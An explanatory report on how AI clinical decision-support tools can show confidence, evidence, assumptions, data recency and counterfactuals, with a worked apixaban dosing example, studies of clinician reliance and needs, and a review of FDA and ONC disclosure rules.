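# Explanation fields for AI clinical recommendations: confidence, evidence, assumptions, data recency and what would change the advice

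## What an AI clinical recommendation contains

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. Much of it only fetches a guideline or displays a test result. An AI recommendation goes further and suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment for a particular patient. The clinician then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

To decide sensibly whether to follow an AI recommendation, a clinician needs to know something about where it came from. Software makers can show this information beside the recommendation. An explanation field is an item of such information that appears with every recommendation, always in the same form. Five fields cover most of what a clinician could use: the confidence level, the evidence, the assumptions, the recency of the data, and what would change the advice. Filling them in does not guarantee better decisions, because information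 that helps a clinician spot bad advice can also make bad advice look well founded.

### Three kinds of system

Risk scores are the simplest basis for a recommendation. A score combines a few facts about the patient into a number that represents the chance of an event. For example, doctors use CHADS2, a scale from 0 to 6, to estimate the risk of stroke. The number becomes a recommendation when someone attaches an action to it, such as offering treatment above a certain level. Ideally that level is the decision threshold, the probability of disease or benefit above which acting is better than not acting.

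An image classifier assigns a scan or photograph to one of several categories. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a project in which Shad and colleagues used neural networks to sort MRI brain scans into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. People cannot tell from a neural network's internal calculations why it chose a class, so the team used a second program, LIME, to estimate which brain regions most influenced the result. LIME approximates how the network behaves on inputs similar to a given scan, and this approximation may misdescribe the network.

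A large language model (LLM) is a system that is trained on text and answers in words. A doctor can give it a whole case and get back a diagnosis or a treatment plan. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool for dermatology, called CORA. It searches a store of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether the passages it found are sufficient, and searches again if they are not. It then writes an answer with links to its sources.

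The type of system limits what can go into the fields. A risk score has a short list of inputs, and anyone can change one and see how the result changes. An image classifier usually gives a number for each category but has no literature to cite. An LLM can write something plausible under all five headings, even if the text doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

### An example: apixaban for a 79-year-old

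For example, a 79-year-old patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. The patient's record gives a weight of 58 kg, recorded 14 months ago, and a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL from nine days ago. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a high value suggests the kidneys are working poorly. Decision-support software recommends apixaban, a drug that reduces clotting, at 5 mg twice daily.

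The recommended dose is correct if the patient's record is accurate. *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's label published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and revised in April 2025, gives 5 mg twice daily as the dose for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. The dose is halved to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the weight criterion but narrowly misses the other two, at age 79 and with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL.

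A bare recommendation gives the clinician none of this:

> Apixaban 5 mg by mouth twice daily.

With all five fields filled in, the same advice looks like this:

| Field | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Confidence level | High (92%) |
| Evidence | US label, section 2.1, revised April 2025; ARISTOTLE, a double-blind randomized trial of apixaban against warfarin |
| Assumptions | Nonvalvular atrial fibrillation; no prosthetic heart valve; no active bleeding; no triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome (a clotting disorder); no drug that raises or lowers apixaban levels |
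| Data recency | Weight: 14 months old. Creatinine: nine days old |
| What would change the advice | Creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, or an 80th birthday: 2.5 mg twice daily |

The confidence level is the system's stated probability that its recommendation is correct, given as a number, a label or both. It is reliable only if the system is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 92% of all recommendations marked 92% are correct. The evidence field names the sources behind the advice. The ARISTOTLE trial applies well to this patient because it set doses by the same two-of-three rule, according to PrescriberPoint's *Apixaban Prescribing Information*, a reprint of the label.

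Assumptions are whatever the system took to be true without confirming it. According to the FDA label, a patient on 5 mg of apixaban who also takes ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir should have half the dose, and apixaban is not recommended for a patient with a prosthetic heart valve. St John's wort, which lowers apixaban levels, is sold without a prescription, so it may well be missing from the patient's record. Data recency is the age of the facts used in the advice. The last field is a counterfactual, a statement of which change in the inputs would have produced different advice.

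The fields make most sense when a clinician reads them together. A new weight would not alter today's dose, although the recorded one is 14 months old and looks like the weakest entry in the record. The patient meets one criterion at 58 kg and none at 65 kg, and the dose is 5 mg either way. The old weight does cast doubt on the last field, which lists what would change the advice. If the patient now weighs more than 60 kg, neither a creatinine of 1.5 nor the birthday would be enough by itself to halve the dose. If the recorded weight still holds, creatinine is the more useful test to repeat, even though that result is much more recent.

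### Facts about the system and facts about the patient

Model-level information describes a system as a whole, including its training data and average accuracy. Case-level information concerns one recommendation for one patient, such as a missing laboratory value. Hildt similarly distinguishes global explanations, which describe a whole model, from local ones, which describe a single prediction, as do Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

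Neither level can replace the other. In the Alzheimer's project that Hildt describes, three networks each classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly, but LIME marked partly different brain regions as relevant for each network. A doctor could not tell from the accuracy figure why a network had classified a given scan as it did.

A confidence level is especially easy to get wrong in this way. If the 92% in the apixaban example is the share of the system's past recommendations that were correct, the same figure would appear beside every patient, including one with no creatinine on record. Data recency also applies to both the patient and the system. The creatinine is nine days old, but the software may be using a drug label several revisions out of date. A summary by CITI Program, a training provider, lists expectations at both levels in the FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support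 Software* (2026). These include the data behind the system, its validation results, and missing or unusual inputs for the individual patient.

### What the 92% is a probability of

A reader in a hurry could take "high (92%)" in at least three ways, and two of them are wrong.

The confidence figure is supposed to be the probability that the recommendation is correct, which requires a standard of correctness, such as agreement with the drug label or with a panel of specialists. If the standard is the label, the dose can be calculated from the inputs with simple arithmetic. If the software does that arithmetic properly, the 8% chance of error implied by a confidence of 92% has to come from doubts about the record and the assumptions.

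The patient's probability of an outcome is separate from whether the recommendation is correct, since a patient can bleed even when the recommendation was right. In the ARISTOTLE trial, major bleeding occurred at a rate of 2.13 per 100 patient-years on apixaban and 3.09 on warfarin, an older anticoagulant. The risk also varies between patients. The FDA label shows that among those on apixaban, people with diabetes bled at 3% a year and people without it at 1.9%.

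The 92% also doesn't express the certainty of evidence, which is how sure we can be of a treatment's effect given the research behind it. In the label, apixaban's hazard ratio for major bleeding compared with warfarin was 0.69 (below 1 means less bleeding), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.80. Compared with aspirin, in a smaller trial called AVERROES, the hazard ratio was 1.54, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.45. The second interval is much wider, and is compatible with anything from slightly less bleeding than on aspirin to more than twice as much. More research could narrow that range, which better software can't do.

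The system's confidence and the certainty of the evidence can move in opposite directions. Suppose the next creatinine is 1.8 and a nurse confirms the weight. The patient now clearly qualifies for 2.5 mg of apixaban, and the confidence level might reasonably go up. But there is less direct evidence about that dose than about 5 mg, because across ARISTOTLE and AVERROES only 602 patients took 2.5 mg, while 11,284 took 5 mg.

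### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor signs for 5 mg although the patient has just said that she started ritonavir last week. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, as when itraconazole is on the medication list, no alert appears, and nobody checks. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, lists the tendency behind omission errors under its own heading because clinicians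 can treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance.

Fluent, confident prose from an LLM might make automation bias more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

A clinician over-relies on AI by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what happened, whatever the cause. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, but a careful doctor who checks everything she can and is still misled has also over-relied.

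A good system can fail to help if its users rely on it too little. Hildt reports on software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. It recognized more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomized trial, dispatchers with the software did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers without it. The alerts included no explanation, which may be why they had so little effect. This is a guess, since no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons, and the tool's fairly high number of false alarms could explain their reluctance just as well.

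### Two measures of reliance

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They calculated two figures, using only the cases in which the first decision and the advice disagreed. When the two agree and the person keeps the same answer, the final decision doesn't show whether they relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

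Adoption of correct advice, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance or RAIR, is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, out of all those where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. Resistance to wrong advice, their relative self-reliance or RSR, is the share in which the clinician held firm, out of all those where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. Take a clinician with 20 cases of the former type and 10 of the latter:

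| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 13 | Correct advice adopted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Wrong advice resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance |

Adoption of correct advice is 13/20, or 65%. Resistance to wrong advice is 6/10, or 60%.

Suppose these 30 disagreements came from 100 cases. In the other 70, the clinician and the AI gave the same answer, which was right in 60 cases and wrong in 10. Alone, the clinician was right in 60 + 10 = 70 cases. With the advice, assuming the clinician kept every answer the AI agreed with, the clinician was right in 60 + 13 + 6 = 79. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, but for four patients the clinician changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

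A second clinician adopts correct advice in 19 of the 20 cases and never resists wrong advice. The total is again 79 (60 + 19 + 0). Average accuracy can therefore be the same for a doctor who resists six in ten wrong suggestions and one who resists none.

Resistance to wrong advice has little effect on average accuracy because wrong advice is less common than correct advice, and it becomes less common as systems improve. This rarity also makes resistance hard to measure. With CORA, the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues went from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy. Their resistance to wrong advice was 64.6%, but that figure is based on only 48 of 736 decisions and has a confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%. Many studies do not report resistance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, nearly all with laypeople, and found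 that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 9 reported resistance.

Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Under that convention, the first clinician above would have 14 cases of over-reliance instead of 4. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers add the two components of reliance together or take their ratio. A sum has the same weakness as accuracy, because high adoption can offset poor resistance.

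Schemmer and colleagues also propose, as a minimum standard, that the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone. The clinician with 79 correct decisions does not meet it, because the AI alone was right in 80 of the 100 cases.

Adoption and resistance have their own weakness, because they score clinicians in hindsight, by whether the AI turned out to be right. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people can learn to spot systematic errors but have no way to detect random ones, so 100% on both measures is only a theoretical goal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis, and proposes separating how often people follow the advice from how well they can tell one situation from another. A doctor who always follows well-calibrated advice marked 92% will be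 wrong about eight times in a hundred, yet may have made a sensible decision every time. Explanation fields can improve on that only if they contain information that distinguishes those eight cases from the other ninety-two.

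## What clinicians ask to be told

Since 2019 researchers have asked clinicians what they would need to know before acting on an AI recommendation. The studies are small, usually with 8 to 21 clinicians, and many concern a tool the participants had never used. They are better evidence of what kinds of information clinicians want than of how many want each kind.

### Two studies from 2019

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency department clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency staff imagined a triage score that put a well-looking patient in a high-risk group.

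Both groups wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgment and decide whether to return to the bedside, order a test or intervene. They also wanted a warning when the model lacked part of the patient's history. They welcomed a certainty score and suggested showing only the predictions with very high certainty, because they already dealt with too many alerts. Good average accuracy would not keep them using the tool. They expected to learn from their own patients "when it's working and when it's limited".

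These clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. An explanation can serve that purpose well even when the recommendation is wrong, so it may not help clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

*Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons behind each prediction, including the system's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view", and what its designers had optimized it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague who gives a second opinion. For instance, if a colleague tends to grade tumors severely, a pathologist can allow for that.

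The pathologists stressed model-level information, while the Toronto clinicians also asked for a good deal of case-level information. This may be because the pathologists were being introduced to a new assistant, whereas the Toronto clinicians were imagining an unexpected alarm.

### The Model Facts label and later model cards

An early attempt at a fixed format came from Duke University, where a team had built a model to predict a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about palliative care, but someone then asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020, *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*).

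An older pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the low score to withhold intensive care would deny these patients the treatment that had made the score low. A team at Duke responded to this kind of danger with a one-page label, "Model Facts", based on product information for food, drugs and devices. Their published example is for a sepsis model (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection).

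| Section of the label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Which model this is, where it is in use, and which release |
| Summary | A short description of the model |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the risk score |
| Validation and performance | Accuracy figures, including local ones, the target population and links to publications |
| Uses and directions | What the model is for and which patients it suits |
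| Warnings | For sepsis: use only in settings where the model has had an evaluation; not after a first episode of sepsis; not in intensive care without further evaluation; no automatic assignment of treatment |
| Other information | Links to further details |

The label describes only the model, so a clinician can learn from it that the sepsis model is unsuitable after a first episode, but not that today's patient is missing a blood test. Sendak and colleagues wrote that the label still needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption.

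*Accelerating health system innovation*, a 2023 account of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's work, describes Model Facts sheets as a standard part of the institute's machine learning projects. The institute's second version, *Model Facts* (2025), adds the items that a US federal disclosure rule requires. The template has lines for clinical trials, the funding source and who carried out external testing.

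The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US organization, produced a similar document called the Applied Model Card. CHAI (2024) describes it as an account of one AI product in one health use. Completing a card is voluntary, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. According to the example card for Aidoc's software for flagging brain bleeds, clinicians should use the preview image in each alert only to decide which scan to read first, not to diagnose. In interviews, clinicians ask for this kind of practical instruction.

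In March 2025, CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* announced that 36 health systems and vendors were moving forward with the cards. Other groups have since proposed their own, including *SMART*, a seven-section template for clinical AI, and *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, both from 2026. But *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 European interview study, describes model cards as "not yet widely used".

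### The Dutch interviews and other recent work

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed three formats to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. The formats were the Model Facts label, a Model Card of the kind Google devised for developers, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers. A researcher had filled in all three for the same prediction model.

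The clinicians wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. One asked, for example, whether a model trained only on N1 patients would still work for an N2 patient. The N category describes how far a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Others asked how many patients the training data included and which groups it left out, such as pregnant women.

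The clinicians also wanted performance figures they could act on. Developers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. One clinician pointed out that a model with a high AUC, such as 0.88, could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular decision. Several wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to base a treatment on.

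The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, though everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their answers. They thought Model Facts was missing the size of the training data and the exclusion criteria. AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside a model's limits, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether the model suited a patient, because a fit 72-year-old may resemble a much younger patient.

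*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, dated November 2026) analyses the same interviews somewhat differently, mainly contrasting clinicians with AI experts. Clinicians wanted guidance on how to use the output and act on it within their existing work, whereas AI experts stressed technical characteristics and performance metrics.

The two analyses are compatible, since a clinician who asks about the training data usually wants to decide whether to use the model for this patient. But the second analysis criticizes the first's assumption that clinicians hesitate because they lack information. The clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors, which no explanation field can provide.

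A 2025 study, *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, reports the views of 20 professionals on AI for patients with several long-term conditions. Nine said a rationale would give them more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. In an example about choosing an antidepressant for a patient on aspirin, one participant wanted to see the bleeding risk of adding sertraline weighed against the weight gain or higher blood pressure that an alternative might cause. Sixteen insisted that people would not use the tool unless it had a simple interface that worked with existing records.

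### The requests and the five fields

Some of the five fields match these requests better than others. The frequencies below are rough estimates from the interviews, because most of the studies don't count requests in a comparable way.

| Field | How often clinicians ask | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | Often | A certainty score for each prediction (Toronto); error rates at the point where treatment changes (Netherlands) |
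| Evidence | Sometimes | Agreement with established practice; benefits and harms of the options; validation papers on request |
| Assumptions | Often | Whether the patient fits the training population; what information the model lacked |
| Data recency | Rarely | Nearest request: how the patient's condition has changed over time (Toronto) |
| What would change the advice | Rarely | Little direct demand; Tonekaboni and colleagues judged counterfactuals a burden when minutes matter |

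Clinicians seldom asked for data recency, probably because of the tools under discussion. A cardiac arrest alarm runs on vital signs that monitors record continuously, so clinicians don't have to worry about old data like the 14-month-old weight in the apixaban example. The interviewers' questions also matter, since the Toronto interview guide included direct questions about confidence, influential measurements and similar patients, but none about the age of the data. Dropping the field because clinicians seldom request it would be a mistake.

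Most of these studies were about risk predictions, which do not come with citations, so they provide little information about what clinicians want from the evidence field when an LLM cites guidelines. One Dutch clinician doubted that colleagues would look at references much.

The most persistent request in Toronto was for the inputs that drove the prediction, which none of the five fields fully covers. A counterfactual gives part of the answer. A clinician who is told that a creatinine of 1.5 would halve the apixaban dose learns that creatinine matters, but does not get a ranking of all the inputs. Clinicians also want to know what to do next, how the system has performed on patients like theirs, and what its designers built it to achieve. Primary care clinicians in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a 2026 review of interview studies, wanted fast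 software that extracts and summarizes the essential data.

### Urgency, experience and familiarity

The Toronto clinicians saw value in similar past cases when working out a diagnosis, but not during an emergency. Even a correct explanation can waste time. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that highlighting a patient's age is useless if the next step would be the same at any age.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. A senior nurse thought junior staff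 needed explanations most. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned how far to rely on it.

This is a problem for fields that always appear in the same form, because an experienced user may stop reading them. The Dutch participants suggested always showing a short summary and giving details on request. That would suit both groups if the summary included anything unusual about the patient.

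Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanations that gave different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians did not mind this much as long as the alert was accurate, which it always was in the scenarios. On a ward, clinicians do not yet know whether an alert is right, and conflicting reasons might be a useful sign that it is wrong.

### Preferring an explanation and deciding well

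In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each clinician reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases with predictions of whether the patient needed hospital or home care, and rated whether each explanation was easy to understand and helped them decide.

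SHAP, which scores how strongly each input pushed the prediction towards hospital or home, did best on both ratings. AraucanaXAI, which produces a small decision tree, came second. A Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another and needs no separate explanation method, came last. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their cases. Emergency doctors were more divided, with 44% for SHAP and 36% for the tree. One of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians who reviewed the same cases often gave different ratings.

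The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and some of these cases may have been borderline. The researchers didn't ask for a decision before showing the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations caused the agreement. Still, high ratings for clarity and usefulness did not mean that clinicians were spotting the errors.

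Clinicians may also ask for information they cannot interpret. Mingels and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frey and colleagues in which health-care participants did not understand the performance table in Model Facts.

Self-reports are common even in studies that go beyond interviews. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking participants. A clinician's report that she trusts a system doesn't show whether she would reject its bad advice. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that later studies use the same before-and-after design as Schemmer and colleagues.

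## What regulators require to be shown

The rules that bear most directly on the five fields come from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, the office that certifies American electronic health records, and the European Union's AI Act. They mostly call for information about the model as a whole. Only the FDA goes into much detail about information on the individual patient, and developers are free to meet its recommendations in other ways.

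### When US software escapes device regulation

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is ordinarily a medical device, which puts it under FDA oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision support out of this system. As the FDA explains in its guidance of January 29, 2026, a program escapes only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
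2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results, guidelines or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, image classifiers such as software that sorts brain scans are devices, no matter how good the accompanying explanation is. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is also a device, because the third criterion covers only software for professionals. Explanations therefore affect legal status mainly for software that works from the written record, such as risk scores built on routine test results.

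The third criterion is difficult to meet for software that gives a single answer. The FDA accepts a list of options, such as a prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, but not a specific directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. In the apixaban example, the drug's label allows only one correct dose for the 79-year-old, but a doctor could reasonably choose a different anticoagulant. The developer would probably have a stronger case for recommending the dose of a drug the doctor had already chosen than for recommending the drug itself.

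### The four disclosures

Most of what the FDA has written about explanations concerns the fourth criterion. It recommends four disclosures, shown here with what each might contain for the apixaban software:

| Disclosure | What the FDA recommends | For the apixaban software |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, the intended professional user and the intended patients | Helps prescribers choose a dose for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation |
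| Inputs | The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have | Age, weight and creatinine, with units and a maximum age for each measurement |
| Method and validation | A plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | The label's two-of-three rule, and how often the software's doses matched those of pharmacists |
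| The patient | Relevant facts about this patient and what is known or unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Weight 58 kg, 14 months old; no information about non-prescription drugs |

The first three can appear in the labeling, which a clinician may read once or never. The fourth belongs in the software's output, so it is the only one that has to be specific to each case.

The third disclosure comes close to what clinicians in the Dutch interviews asked for. The FDA wants the data described well enough for professionals to judge whether it represents their own patients, for instance by disease, sex, ethnicity or collection site. The developer's validation results should show any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. The FDA applies all this however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, so a developer can't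 leave out the basis of a recommendation because the algorithm is a trade secret.

Sources should carry a date or version. The FDA gives clinical practice guidelines as its example. In a footnote on drug information, it adds that developers should keep that information current, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the latest version, such as a link to DailyMed, a US government collection of drug labels. A doctor could follow that link and discover that the apixaban software was using a label several revisions old.

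The agency also warns against information overload. It wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate, much as the Dutch participants suggested. It leaves developers to work out which information is most relevant, and says that some may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

None of the four disclosures is compulsory. The statute requires that professionals be able to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA's list is one way to meet that requirement, and the agency accepts alternatives that serve the same purpose. A company can also choose not to seek the exemption and market its product as a device.

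The FDA's January 2026 revision changed little in this part of the guidance, although Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, found that the disclosures from the 2022 version remain, with a stronger emphasis on usability.

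### Urgent decisions

The FDA regulates software that supports a critical, time-sensitive decision as a device, however well the software explains its advice. It reasons that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Its list of devices includes software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The cardiac arrest alarm that the Toronto clinicians imagined would also be a device by this reasoning.

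Since the January revision, the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, as two FDA officials explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). One of their examples is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against the program if it predicts future risk in general. If it uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion and the FDA would regulate it.

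The exclusion means the FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion apply least to the tools that users have the least opportunity to check. Makers of those tools must instead meet the FDA's requirements for device manufacturers.

### Two tools that fail and three that pass

The FDA's worked examples are more demanding than its list. One describes software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after an annual mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The labeling covers the software's purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons:

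- The clinician cannot tell which information the software took from the record or from the radiologist's report.
- She has no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, so she cannot judge whether the results apply more widely.
- She does not learn which key variables influenced the recommendation.

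The last of these reasons matches the most persistent request in Toronto. The list of four disclosures doesn't explicitly mention influential variables, but a developer who relies on the list alone and omits those variables could fail the test.

The other failure is a tool that ranks depression treatments by analyzing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It shows the clinician which facts from the record it used, but it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show considerations such as warnings and contraindications from the drugs' labels.

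A tool for ranking chemotherapy drugs passes with almost the same design as the depression tool. It provides the full study reports and briefly summarizes each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether the trial was randomized. It also explains the ranking, identifies the studies closest to the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and shows label warnings. The clinician can check the ranking against its sources, which she could not do with the depression tool.

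A program for end-stage kidney disease also passes. It matches the patient's data to the criteria in practice guidelines, shows how they match, and indicates whether the record lacked any expected information. The third passing example tracks the daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease. It shows the date of the measurement and warns about days without data or large daily swings. This is the only example addressing the fourth criterion in which the FDA mentions the date of a patient's own measurement.

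All these examples concern what a clinician could review. The statutory test is likewise whether the software is "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review. It does not cover whether clinicians carry out that review, or whether they reject more bad advice when they do. A developer could satisfy every recommendation with a well-organized screen, even if busy doctors close it immediately.

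### The 31 source attributes

Electronic health records have a different regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients need certified systems to avoid payment cuts. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, so a condition of certification can affect nearly every American hospital.

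ONC finalized such a condition in December 2023, in a rule known as HTI-1. It appeared in the Federal Register on January 9, 2024 (ONC (2024) is the official text) and set out "source attributes", which are facts about a decision-support tool that users must be able to look up. The longest list applied to predictive tools, meaning those that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. It contained 31 attributes in nine groups:

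| Group | Attributes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, meaning of the output and its type |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data and who was not; demographic and social variables among the inputs; how representative and relevant the data are |
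| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the testing took place, who did it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's test data and on outside data; studies of the effect on patients' outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks validity and fairness over time; results on local data |
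| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Several of these items answer questions from the interviews, such as which patients the training data left out and how the tool performs on local patients. For some items, including external validation and local results, the software could simply indicate that no information was available.

Every attribute describes the model as a whole rather than an individual recommendation, and a clinician might not see any of them. Developers had to provide the information in plain language, but they could display it directly, put it on a screen the user clicks through to, or provide an outside link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association.

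The duty applied to developers of certified record systems and covered the predictive tools they supplied as part of those systems, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It applied whether or not the FDA considered a tool a device. A hospital could therefore receive source attributes for a sepsis model built into its record system but not for a similar model it bought separately.

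### Why ONC removed them

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a much broader deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Its stated aims were to reduce burden, offer flexibility and support innovation (Federal Register, 2025). The final rule followed on October 28, 2026, with an effective date of December 28, 2026. It abandoned many of the proposed cuts but still removed all source-attribute requirements, both for predictive tools and for simpler ones based on published evidence. It also removed the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

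The agency's stated reasons were partly about reducing the time developers spend on compliance. It said developers "will have more time to support providers’ specific technological needs" (Federal Register, p. 67917, quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) estimated that the original proposal as a whole would save more than 1.4 million compliance hours in the first year, or about 4,000 per developer. Only part of that saving would have come from the source attributes.

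Another reason was that the attributes did not seem useful. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that in the final rule ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes.

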